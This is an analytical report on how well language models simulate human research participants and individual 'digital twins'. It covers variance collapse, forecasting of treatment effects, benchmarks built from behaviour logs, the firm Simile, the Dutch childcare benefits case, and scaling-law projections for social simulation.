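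Shao and colleagues also show how easily a simulation can appear to match human results. They counted a prediction as a match if it was within 0.2 standard deviations of the human effect, after allowing for statistical uncertainty. (The standard deviation measures how much individual answers vary.) GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 comparisons, but always predicting zero matched 72, because many real effects are tiny. Reporting only the 58 matches would therefore credit GPT-4 with many results that took no skill to predict. However, GPT-4 matched 16 comparisons that the zero forecast missed. A model that ignored the treatments would be expected to do this fewer than two times, so GPT-4 was clearly responding to their content.

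### Variance collapse

Researchers standardise an effect by dividing the difference between averages by the spread of answers. Variance collapse shrinks that spread, which can inflate the effect even when the averages are right. Shao and colleagues measured both real and simulated effects against the spread of real people's answers, so GPT-4's exaggeration in that archive was in the averages themselves.

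In the vaccine example, the difference is 0.3 points. If real answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standardised effect is 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2, which most psychologists would call small. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the effect becomes 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.0, which is very large.

Variance collapse also makes chance differences look like discoveries. With n people in each group, a common test of significance is approximately

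t = standardised effect × √(n / 2)

and researchers usually call a difference significant if t is above about 2. With 100 people per group, an effect of 0.2 gives a t of 1.4 and an effect of 1.0 gives 7.1. Now suppose the message does nothing, but an accident of wording shifts the model's average answer by 0.1 points. Among real people a difference that small would give a t of about 0.5. Among the simulated people it gives 2.4, and the researcher reports an effect that doesn't exist.

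One cause is that a short description leaves out most of what makes people differ. Real women who fit the Ohio voter's description would give answers all along the scale, but a model that outputs the most likely answer for such a woman may give a 4 nearly every time. Ye and colleagues also blame the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, which makes its simulated participants more alike.

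Training a language model on individual people's answers doesn't fully solve the problem of its answers varying too little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) examined Socrates, a language model fine-tuned on responses from social science experiments. On outcomes kept out of training, the median standard deviation of its answers was 49% of the human one, enough to double a standardised effect. Its answers varied less than people's on 92.4% of the outcomes, and on 28 outcomes it gave every simulated person the same answer.

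False positives were common when Cui, Li and Zhou used language models to replicate 156 psychology and management experiments. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) report in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that the models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A researcher who screened ideas with the worst of these models would have kept most of the ones that don't work. The replication rate dropped from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

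Researchers can partly correct for variance collapse by dividing the simulated difference by the spread of answers in a real survey, but this does not correct errors in the averages.

### Newer models

Not all newer models double the size of effects as GPT-4, a 2023 model, did. Hoq and Weninger used language models to repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some of them with a credibility label from an AI system. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variation in people's ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 17% in a small Llama model's. GPT-5.2's bias towards headlines that favour one's own side was also close to the human bias (0.43 points against 0.50), while the Llama model showed none.

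Shao and colleagues ran a harder test with Claude Sonnet 5.5, based on two experiments that told people how many of their compatriots support action on climate change. The messages hardly changed what people intended to do, with effects of 0.007 standard deviations of the human answers among 4,003 Americans and 0.031 among 3,361 people in 11 countries. Sonnet's effects were 0.028 and 0.040, so it did not exaggerate much, but a forecast of zero would have been as accurate.

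The American message did change people's beliefs about others' views, by 0.351 standard deviations. Sonnet underestimated this effect, shifting its simulated Americans' beliefs by only 0.065 standard deviations, less than a fifth as much. It did so although it recognised the American experiment in all 20 of the researchers' checks.

The huge errors that general-purpose models made in the tests of Chiron probably came largely from variance collapse. It can't inflate the modest effects in Shao and colleagues' results, because they divide by the human spread, so the two findings may be compatible. Newer models may have become better at predicting averages while their simulated people remain too much alike.

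Another option is to ask a model to predict a study's result directly, without simulating anyone. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the advance plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and asked for the expected effect and a range around it. One question was how much a set of minimum-order offers would change the share of visitors who buy something from a shop. The models had no internet access, and Vivalt used only papers whose results came out after each model's training data ended.

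GPT-6 Astra made 862 such forecasts for 21 papers. Half were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported effect. Its mean squared error was 47% lower than that of always predicting zero, and 39% lower than that of predicting the average effect in the other papers. There was no sign of GPT-4's doubling. Vivalt also asked six models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, and five of them gave ranges that contained it 75 to 83% of the time. They tended to give wider ranges for effects that turned out to be harder to predict, so a user would have had some warning about which forecasts to distrust.

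This is the best published evidence that current models can predict how treatments change behaviour, but the sample is selective. Vivalt's method produced 14,103 questions, but only 1,459 matched the finished papers clearly enough to enter the main analysis. The studies also had unusually detailed plans, and forecasts tended to be better when the plan was longer, so forecasts for an official's one-paragraph policy idea would probably have larger errors. The results also don't show that simulated respondents would have done worse on the same trials.

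### Field experiments

Field experiments measure what people do in ordinary settings, such as whether they give to a charity or enrol in a health plan. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) took 276 of them from leading economics journals and split their findings into 1,261 conclusions. For each true conclusion, such as "housing vouchers reduce employment", a language model wrote one version with the relationship reversed and one with no relationship. GPT-4o then read a description of the experiment and picked one of the three versions, 20 times for each conclusion.

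The model was right 78% of the time when it first worked out which factors mattered, and 75% when it answered at once. Picking at random would give 33%, but published conclusions usually report that something had an effect, so a guesser who never chose "no relationship" might get close to 50%. The test covers only the direction of effects, and Chen and colleagues removed the numbers from conclusions that had them.

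The average also doesn't show that the model was right almost every time on 71% of the conclusions and wrong almost every time on 18%. Asking it repeatedly and checking whether its answers agree wouldn't expose the failures, because it is just as consistent when it is wrong.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, but their results support this only weakly. In some versions of the test, models did better on conclusions about ethnicity when those conclusions were positive in tone. But in the version that reached 78%, none of the patterns for those three topics was statistically significant, and topic and tone together explained only about 2% of the differences in accuracy. We still mostly don't know why the model fails on that 18%, so a user can't identify those cases in advance.

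GPT-4o may also have recalled some results from its training data, which ended in October 2023. It did best on papers published in 2024, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that it wasn't recalling results. But economics papers often circulate as drafts for years before a journal publishes them, so the model may have seen drafts of some of the 2024 papers.

Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, asked models to predict the sizes of effects as well as their directions, and the results were much worse. They tested GPT-4o and four smaller open-weight models on two field trials that encouraged people in rural Ghana and in Sweden to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Official records showed who was vaccinated. When the models had no data from the trial itself, their predicted vaccination rates were wrong by up to 75 percentage points. In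 Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points among the participants set aside for testing. The four open-weight models, fine-tuned on related trials and surveys, predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points.

GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, which looks impressive. But that is the figure in the published paper, so the model may have remembered it.

Batistoni and colleagues then fine-tuned the open-weight models on a pilot sample, a fifth of each trial. The models' predicted vaccination rates became about as accurate as the pilot's own, but their predicted treatment effects reflected the pilot's errors. The payment happened to raise vaccination by only 1.6 points in the Swedish pilot, and the models trained on that pilot alone predicted an increase of 1.6 to 2.8 points. Across all five Swedish treatments, their typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, no better than the 2.3 points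 from predicting that no treatment has any effect.

The trials were too noisy to prove that the models had learned nothing, especially in Ghana, where vaccination varied greatly from village to village. None of the models was near the late-2026 frontier. The study does establish that a simulation can reproduce how many people get vaccinated without reproducing what persuades them.

### Pilot studies or replacements

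Few researchers object to using simulations to prepare an experiment. Stanford (2025) reports that Anthis, who led a review of 53 studies comparing language models with human participants, is optimistic about the models as a research tool, but says their answers are often biased, too uniform or too eager to please, and don't carry over well to new settings. Bickley sees a role for simulations alongside small pilot studies, such as comparing versions of a vaccination message. A team with 50 candidate messages and money to test five needs only a ranking, which GPT-4 provided fairly well even though it predicted effects twice their real size. If the ranking is wrong, the team loses some good ideas, but the trial with real people will still show whether the chosen five work.

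Using a simulation to plan the size of an experiment is riskier, because the number of participants needed varies inversely with the square of the expected effect. A rule of thumb is 16 / d² people per group, where d is the standardised effect, so an effect of 0.2 requires 400 people per group. If a simulation doubles that effect to 0.4, a researcher who trusts it will recruit only 100 per group and probably miss the real effect.

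The serious dispute is about whether simulations can replace human participants entirely. Supporters argue that simulations could be used to study small minorities or people in the past, or to answer questionnaires too long for a human to finish. Hullman and colleagues reply that a model that matches human results in some experiments may not match them in the next. Only one of the 53 studies in Anthis's review compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions.

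Errors that cancel out on average can still produce a false finding. If left-wing and right-wing voters both give £10 to a charity, and a model predicts £10.50 for one group and £9.50 for the other, the average is correct but the predictions show a £1 political divide that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a language model labelled 90% of cases correctly. When researchers used its labels in a regression, ranges that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 40% of the time.

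The same objection applies to synthetic opinion polls. A poll measures what a society thinks at a particular moment, while a language model draws on older text. Bickley warns that this gap may matter most for new issues, fast-moving events and groups that write little online. Clients also have the most reason to pay for a poll in these cases, because they can't get the answer from older surveys.

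One compromise is to combine simulated answers with real ones. Suppose a model predicts that 58% of 10,000 people support a tax. Researchers ask 500 of them, and 52% say yes, but the model had predicted 60% for those 500. The prediction was 8 points too high, so the researchers subtract 8 points from 58% and estimate that 50% of the whole group supports the tax. If the 500 are a random sample, this correction removes the model's bias, even if the model is poor. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) develop several versions of this method, and software for choosing among them, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*.

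A model that predicts poorly doesn't save much money, though. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues found that adding predictions helped at most as much as recruiting 15% more participants, or about 250 people. An ordinary regression on four survey questions about vaccines came within three percentage points of that gain.

On this evidence, it is reasonable to use simulations to choose which survey messages to test, but not to decide whether a message works. Direct forecasts like Vivalt's may deserve more weight when no trial is possible, because the alternative is usually someone's guess.

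### Populations and outcomes without good tests

Most of the successes come from studies of American adults who read a short text and immediately answered questions about it. Even within that group, Bickley notes, GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican respondents. The 11-country climate experiment included only people who already believed in climate change, and its effect on intentions was close to zero, so it provides little evidence about whether models can predict large effects abroad. The Ghanaian trial is a rare test in a poor rural population, but it tested only older or smaller models.

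There is also little evidence on treatments that aren't text, such as a visit from a nurse, or on whether people keep up a new habit for months. Few studies simulate people who influence one another. Shao and colleagues simulated an experiment in which five people each know different facts and must pool them to make a good decision. Real groups shared 2.9 more of the 30 facts when they had an AI facilitator. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 playing all five members, groups shared 1.0 more, and with a Mistral model they shared 1.8 fewer. Sonnet's groups couldn't have matched the human increase, because they shared 27.2 facts without a facilitator, which left only 2.8 to add.

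## Digital twins, behaviour logs and commercial use

A digital twin has to match one particular person. That is harder than getting a country's average right, which a simulated survey can do even if none of its simulated people resembles anyone real. Companies already sell simulations developed from the idea of digital twins.

### The study of 1,052 Americans

*LLM Agents Grounded in Self-Reports Enable General-Purpose Simulation of Individuals* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes digital twins of 1,052 American adults. In the summer of 2024, each participant spent about two hours talking to an AI interviewer. It asked fixed questions from an existing sociological interview, including one asking for the person's life story, and improvised follow-up questions. Participants then answered the core of the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances,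 and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

Building a twin this way takes no model training. The researchers put the whole transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person would. Other twins got the person's survey answers instead of the interview, or both. To stop the twins from looking up answers, Park and colleagues removed each survey question from the input when a twin was answering it. They also dropped 27 questions that nearly repeated something in the interview. They scored the twins against the participants' second set of answers.

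The transcripts still contain some of the survey answers in different words. According to Park and colleagues, the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and enough information to infer it for about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. A short interview might work nearly as well as a long one, since removing a random 80% of the transcript reduced the twins' accuracy by only about two percentage points.

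### What the 85% figure means

The 2024 version of the paper became known for its figure of 85%, which is the twins' accuracy relative to people's own consistency, not the share of answers the twins got right. In the April 2026 version, the interview twins matched 65.7% of answers exactly, so they got about one in three wrong. Participants matched 79.5% of their own answers, which gives the twins a normalised accuracy of 83%.

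In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a new version of the paper that replaces the older model GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5. The first column below gives its results on the General Social Survey, and the other two are derived from it. The last column is completeness, which uses the most common answer as the naive guess and people's own consistency as the ceiling.

| Prediction based on | Exact matches | Normalised accuracy | Completeness |
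|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person's own earlier answers | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The demographic twins barely beat a guess that ignores the person, although normalised accuracy makes them look three-quarters of the way to perfect. The interview twins still do well on the stricter measure, closing half or two-thirds of the gap between that guess and people's own consistency. Even though that consistency is only a rough ceiling, this result shows that the interview twins predict individuals.

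The personality results also need careful interpretation. The best twins' scores correlated at 0.86 with participants' own, but demographic twins reached 0.73. This correlation compares the pattern of five traits within each person. Most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a twin can score well by giving everyone that typical profile. On the five-point scale, the demographic twins were off by 0.65 points on average, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The best twins were off by 0.47, and participants differed from their own earlier scores by 0.30.

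The twins failed in the economic games, where participants decided, for instance, how much money to share with a stranger or whether to cooperate with a partner who might cheat. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' errors ranged from 0.27 to 0.29, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. Twins with the most information did no better than those with only demographic facts. Better predictions were possible, since participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by only 0.21. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to "hyper-rationality", a tendency of simulated players to choose more like someone who just wants to earn as much as possible.

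A smaller open model that the researchers fine-tuned on participants' answers reached 0.24 in the games by giving nearly everyone the same answer. Giving everyone the same answer can beat guessing the average because the median minimises this kind of error. The twins may therefore have done worse than guessing the median for everyone.

### Nineteen new studies

In September 2026, Science News published a much less favourable verdict, *AI agents aren't ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026). It is based on *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), research that appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

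Peng and colleagues started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They invited these people back for 19 new preregistered studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as what participants thought of hiring algorithms and whether they would share a particular article. Each person's digital twin, usually GPT-4.1 prompted with all of that person's earlier answers, answered the same questions.

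| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here measures how close a twin's answer is to the person's, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Twins built from 500 answers were not significantly more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins capture differences between people on the same question, but at 0.197 it was still weak. If answers follow a bell curve, the twins with 500 answers would correctly pick which of two people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 55% for the demographic twins and 50% for random guessing.

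Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none raised the correlation above 0.232. Twins based on Centaur did worse than those based on GPT-4.1. The twins also got nearly perfect scores on factual questions that real participants often got wrong. In a classic experiment on default options, the twins strongly favoured the default, as the published literature would predict, but they showed no such effect in a newly designed experiment. This suggests that some of their apparent understanding of people is recall of published findings.

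### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from scoring. Before Peng and colleagues ran their studies, *Twin-2K-500* had reported that its twins were about 88% as accurate as people's own repeated answers. *Item-Mean Surrogates* compares twins with a forecast that gives everyone the average human answer to each question. In its reconstruction of the *Twin-2K-500* test, the forecast reached 92.6% of people's own consistency and the twins reached 89.0%. The forecast also beat the twins in the other three datasets examined, including Peng and colleagues' studies.

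Correlations can hide the same problem if researchers calculate them across questions. Suppose nearly everyone rates holidays at 6 and dentist visits at 2. If a twin predicts those two ratings for everyone, its predictions will correlate highly with almost any individual's answers across the two questions. But it can't show who likes holidays more than other people do, which is what Peng and colleagues measured.

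But scoring can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues' best twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. The questions matter too. In Twin-2K-500, about 61% of the variation around the average answers was stable when people answered again about four weeks later. Most of this stable variation was specific to the question, as when someone is strict about tax fraud but relaxed about speeding. The twins recovered only about a tenth of the question-specific variation, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%.

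The twins did much better on questions about support for policies than on others. The question-specific part that they recovered made up 13.4% of the variation between people on ten policy questions, but only 0.4% on 29 other questions, which had nearly as much stable variation to find. General Social Survey questions are mostly about attitudes and circumstances, which a life story or other survey answers can reveal. Many of Peng and colleagues' tasks had little to do with the twins' records. Neither did Park and colleagues' economic games, where their twins also failed, so the two studies' results are more consistent than their headline findings suggest.

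The remaining conflict is over whether twins' answers are closer to those of the people they represent or to those of a generic model. Peng and colleagues found that they were closer to the generic model's. When Park and colleagues ran a similar test, twins based on interviews and surveys matched their own person 73% of the time and a generic simulation 64%. Park and colleagues used both a newer model and more familiar questions, so it isn't clear which made the difference. Running Opus 5.5 on the 19 new studies would help settle this.

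Most other tests in 2026 gave results closer to Peng and colleagues'. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) had models predict personality from people's writing, and most predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce average effects in behavioural experiments but gave little information about which people differed from the average. Adding the twins' predictions to a study therefore didn't reliably reduce the number of human participants it needed.

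Digital twins may predict better if they make better use of the records. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full list of a person's answers with a learned summary of what is relevant to each question, and exact accuracy on Twin-2K-500 rose from about 57% to 62%. *Item-Mean Surrogates* reports that an ordinary regression explained two to three times as much of the variation between people as the twins did from the same records. But the regression had to learn from other people's answers to the same question. A twin doesn't need those answers, so it is most useful for questions nobody has asked yet, although its predictions are also hardest to check on those questions.

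### Records of what people did

Apps and exchanges record what people do over months, which adds to the information from interviews and questionnaires. Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict the next entry in these records.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces OmniBehavior, a benchmark built from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform where people also shop and watch live broadcasts. The benchmark covers 200 users and 2.12 million interactions over three months in 2025. A model receives part of a user's history and a description of a new situation, such as a video or a product, and predicts what the user did.

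Most of the scores are for predicting yes-or-no actions, such as liking a video, which are hard to score fairly because they are rare. If a user likes 5 of 100 videos, a model that never predicts a like is right 95% of the time. The benchmark therefore uses the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted likes that were correct with the share of actual likes that the model predicted. On this measure, a model that never predicts a like scores zero, and one that predicts 15 likes and gets 3 right scores 30 out of 100.

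The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an overall score of 44.55, and three human annotators averaged 56.11 on a sample of the tasks. The overall score is an average of six quite different scores, so it doesn't mean that Opus predicted 44.55% of actions. The annotators were strangers reading the logs, and their score isn't an upper limit on how well the actions can be predicted. The models are about a year old, and the comparison doesn't include a conventional recommendation system, the obvious alternative for predicting clicks and purchases.

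The benchmark does show that personal history matters. With a user's own history, one model ranked an action the user took above one they didn't take 67% of the time, compared with 52% without any history and 49% with somebody else's. Chen and colleagues also traced 180 purchases and similar events, and found that more than 60% depended on something the user had seen or done over three days earlier. Even so, longer histories did not reliably help.

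The models consistently overestimated engagement, by 40 to 60%. Real users took fewer than 10% of the opportunities to like, buy or otherwise engage. Simulated customers were also too polite and differed from one another much less than real users did. A company using them to find customers about to leave would probably miss many of the unhappy ones.

A second benchmark, *BehaviorBench* (Yang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), uses public records from Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens. (It is unrelated to Huang and colleagues' benchmark of the same name, which uses economic games and questionnaires.) The records cover 2,000 wallets, which are accounts without real names. In 141,445 cases, a model predicts which side of a market a wallet ends up on, and in 1,485,972 it predicts a single trade. Most of these cases are for training, and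 the test sets contain 22,204 and 59,560 cases respectively.

GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model on both tasks. It predicted a wallet's final side correctly 73.2% of the time when given a written profile of the wallet's past behaviour, and the direction of a trade 75.4% of the time when given the wallet's recent trades. Without history, accuracy was about 53% on both tasks. Apparently, a profile captures lasting tendencies, while the next trade depends more on what the trader has just done. The main comparison doesn't include simple rules such as "the wallet will do the same as last time", so it is hard to tell how much of the gain required a language model.

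Some of these traders may be programs. Bitquery (2026), a data company, found that wallets placing orders around the clock made 63% of all trades on Polymarket between September 2025 and August 2026. Yang and colleagues used data only up to December 2025, before a sharp rise in trading that they think automation may explain, and they filtered out wallets with unusual bursts of activity. That should have removed many of the programs, but probably not all. A program that follows a fixed rule is easier to predict than a person, so any that remained may have raised the scores.

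### What people say and what they do

The twins are best at predicting what people say. Park and colleagues found that adding interviews and surveys to demographic facts raised accuracy on survey questions by 12 points but did not improve predictions of choices in games with real money. They suggest that interviews may reveal people's values without showing how those values affect behaviour under particular incentives. For example, someone may sincerely describe herself as generous but still keep most of the money when nobody will find out.

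Honest answers can also be poor forecasts because circumstances change. A person who plans to exercise on Tuesday may have to work late. Some answers also aren't entirely honest, and a model that learns about a person from an interview may reproduce their flattering self-image. The model may also add its own bias toward socially acceptable answers. Peng and colleagues found that their twins did worse on questions where one answer was more socially acceptable, apparently because the twins chose it more often than people did.

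Logs avoid these problems but have others. A purchase record doesn't show whether the buyer wanted the item or needed a gift, and a video log covers only the videos the app offered. Past behaviour also can't reveal a plan that someone hasn't acted on yet, such as having a child.

Self-reports and observed behaviour should therefore work better together than apart, and Park and colleagues propose combining them. The studies so far can't show how much this would help, because none has both long interviews and long behaviour logs from the same people.

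### Simile

Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, who worked on the 1,052-person study, co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of customers, employees and populations. In February 2026, Simile wrote on its homepage that it was building "a foundation model that predicts human behavior in any situation". In Sequoia Capital's *Simulating Humans at Scale*, Park describes AGI and simulation as two separate pillars of the advanced societies in science fiction.

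Investors have put a lot of money into the idea. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented Simile, reports that the company raised $100 million in its first large funding round, led by Index Ventures. Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI* later announced more than $200 million in funding for Simile at a valuation of $2 billion.

Simile's homepage lists CVS Health, Telstra, Wealthfront, Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú among its clients. Their testimonials are mostly about speed and reach. Wealthfront's head of user research, for example, credits Simile with expanding the scope of the firm's qualitative research fifteenfold. That doesn't show that the simulated customers answered as real ones would have.

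Simile also offers simulations based on Gallup's nationally representative panel and calls them "empirically validated", but its homepage gave no error rates. The founders' academic study can't supply them, because its participants consented only to academic use and the commercial product has to rely on other data. Four of the study's authors also own part of Simile or co-founded it, although the study's design and data collection predate the company. Peng and colleagues had no such stake and mention Simile by name, but they tested twins they had built themselves from public data. Their results therefore don't measure the accuracy of Simile's product, though they are a reason to doubt that a long questionnaire is enough to predict individuals in new settings.

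The claim about "any situation" conflicts with the founders' paper. Its twins predicted games no better than the average did, and the paper warns that an interview about fashion would not be worthwhile for questions about exercise. Simile's clients may need something less ambitious. A drinks company choosing between two labels only needs to know which one more people will buy, and a simulation could get that right even if it predicted each individual poorly.

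### The Dutch childcare benefits case

A drinks company that relies on an inaccurate simulation of its customers loses its own money on a bad label, but when a government acts on a wrong prediction about someone, that person is harmed. The best-known case of a government acting on such a prediction involved a risk score much simpler than a digital twin.

*Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used from 2013 to decide which applications for childcare benefit its officials should check. The model learned from earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score. An applicant's lack of Dutch nationality raised the score. The applications with the highest scores went to an official, who got no explanation of the scores.

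A check could be ruinous. The authority often stopped payments during an investigation, and it could demand back the entire benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. It wrongly pursued tens of thousands of families. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

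The model was only one cause. Officials and courts read the law as requiring full repayment even for minor errors, and some investigations began with suspicions about a childcare agency rather than a score from the model. Even a correct prediction that a form contained a mistake would have harmed a family if the authority treated the mistake as fraud.

Inaccurate scores make this worse, particularly when what they predict is rare. Suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 families commit fraud, and that a model flags 80% of them and only 5% of the honest families. It flags 1,600 fraudsters and 4,900 honest families, so about three-quarters of the families it flags have done nothing wrong. The model could still help officials decide whose paperwork to read first. A false alarm takes a few minutes of an honest family's time if an official phones to ask for a missing form, but it can bankrupt them if the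 authority stops the payments and demands €30,000.

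## Whether general progress improves the prediction of people

A more accurate model would wrongly flag fewer honest families. If models get better at predicting people as their general ability improves, the easiest way to get a more accurate one would be to wait for the next general-purpose model. Two large studies suggest that they usually do, but the gains are uneven, and neither study covers the reasoning models of 2026.

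### How a scaling law works

A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. The usual form for compute is

log(error) = intercept + slope × log(compute)

The slope is negative if more compute reduces the error. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the error by the same factor, 10^slope. With a slope of −0.25 the factor is 0.56, so an error of 1.00 falls to 0.56 after one tenfold increase, 0.32 after two and 0.18 after three. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less error.

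This formula omits the constant that some scaling laws include for error that no model can remove. The constant matters when predicting people, because their choices are partly inconsistent. A curve fitted to weak models, whose errors are far above this minimum, can look straight and still flatten out later.

### The study by Ziems and colleagues

The most direct test is *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026), which uses three tasks. In the first, a model predicts how a narrow group, such as religious working-class women in rural Bangladesh, answered questions in the World Values Survey. In the second, it predicts each participant's next choice in experiments from Psych-101, the collection used to train Centaur. The third uses Americans' Changing Lives, which interviewed the same people six times between 1986 and 2019. For example, the model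 might see how often someone phoned friends in 1989, 1994, 2001 and 2011, and predict their answer for 2019.

The researchers first tested 85 small models that had the same design and were trained on the same collection of web text. Training compute ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 operations. For each compute budget, they compared larger models trained on less text with smaller models trained on more, and used the best combination. Compute explained 97% of the variation in error on Psych-101, 88% on the life survey and 85% on the World Values Survey. Nobody had trained these models to predict people, so any skill they had at it came from ordinary web text.

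These small models were too weak to show how error translates into accuracy, so Ziems and colleagues tested 35 larger open models, with up to 70 billion parameters, and fitted a second curve to convert one into the other. They used only base models, which predict text and have not had the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

Combining the two curves gives estimates of how much compute better predictions would take. In one experiment about learning from rewards, the best model predicted 72% of choices, and reaching 90% would take about 40 times as much compute. On the life survey, the best model was right 65% of the time, and gaining five more percentage points would take over 1,000 times as much compute. Ziems and colleagues put the upper limit on accuracy there at 77%. For Myanmar, the country with the worst survey predictions, they estimate the error would approach zero with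 83 times as much compute.

### Checking the arithmetic

The Myanmar figure doesn't follow from the stated formula. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match exactly. The best model's error was 0.48, and the slope is −0.25. Under the formula, 83 times as much compute would multiply the error by 0.33, reducing it to about 0.16. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 8,500 times as much compute.

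A footnote shows that the 83 comes from 10^(0.48/0.25). This assumes the error falls by 0.25 with every tenfold increase in compute, so the error itself, rather than its logarithm, follows a straight line. The appendix calls the fits "log-linear", which can mean either form, so it doesn't settle which one the researchers used. But a straight line can't hold indefinitely, because it would soon predict a negative error, which is impossible for this measure.

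The 77% limit on the life survey has a similar problem, because the fitted line can't stay straight all the way to zero error. On that line, reducing the error by 0.36 adds 5 points of accuracy, so removing all 0.9 would add 12.5 points to the current 65%. But a model with zero error would have given every actual answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would also be 100%. The real limit depends on how far people's earlier answers determine their later ones, which the study didn't measure. The study also gives no score for repeating each person's 2011 answer, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% required a language model.

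The 90% projection for the learning experiment assumes that people are that predictable. In the game with two slot machines that Luo and colleagues studied, neural networks trained on a very large set of choices reached only 76 to 82% accuracy. That was a different game, but the result shows how a projection that doesn't include a minimum error can exceed the accuracy that people's behaviour allows.

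### From compute to years

Training compute for leading models has grown roughly three- to fivefold a year. At a steady rate, the number of years needed is the logarithm of the compute multiple divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth:

| Projection | Compute needed | Years at 3× a year | Years at 4× | Years at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning experiment, 72% to 90% | 40 times | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
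| Myanmar error to zero (straight line) | 83 times | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Myanmar error to 0.05 (stated formula) | 8,500 times | 8.2 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Life survey, 65% to 70% | 1,000 times | 6.3 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

These years count from the models that Ziems and colleagues tested, not from today. The best model on the life survey was Yi 1.5 34B, an open model from 2024 with 34 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on 3.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), which took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the standard rule of six per parameter per token. The largest training runs of early 2024 probably used tens of times as many, and fourfold annual growth for two and a half years would multiply that by 32. The largest models of 2026 may therefore have used close to 1,000 times Yi's compute. If so, someone could test the life-survey projection now.

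The conversion also assumes that the curves continue far beyond the data. Yi used about 7,000 times as much compute as the largest of the 85 controlled models, so a model with 1,000 times Yi's compute would use about seven million times as much. Held, one of the study's authors, has predicted a larger model's error to within 0.2%, but that was a 300-fold extrapolation. Ziems and colleagues describe their projections as rough magnitudes rather than precise forecasts.

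Developers would also have to use the extra compute to train models on text, although they now use a growing amount for reinforcement learning on code and mathematics. If they increased a model's size and its training data in equal proportion, using 1,000 times Yi's compute would require about 32 times as much text, or more than 100 trillion tokens. Better training methods could shorten the wait by getting more out of each operation, but later training the model to be an assistant could undo some of the gain.

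### Populations and tasks that lag

Ziems and colleagues combined the 35 open models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming into a single measure of general ability. This measure explained 60% of the differences between models in how well they predicted Canadians' survey answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

The likely reason is that the models' training text covered some places more than others. In a sample of a billion tokens of web text, the researchers counted 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of cities in Myanmar. Across the eight places they list, a model's general ability was a better guide to how accurately it predicted survey answers where the text mentioned local cities more often. Eight places are too few to rule out other explanations, such as surveys that use unfamiliar categories.

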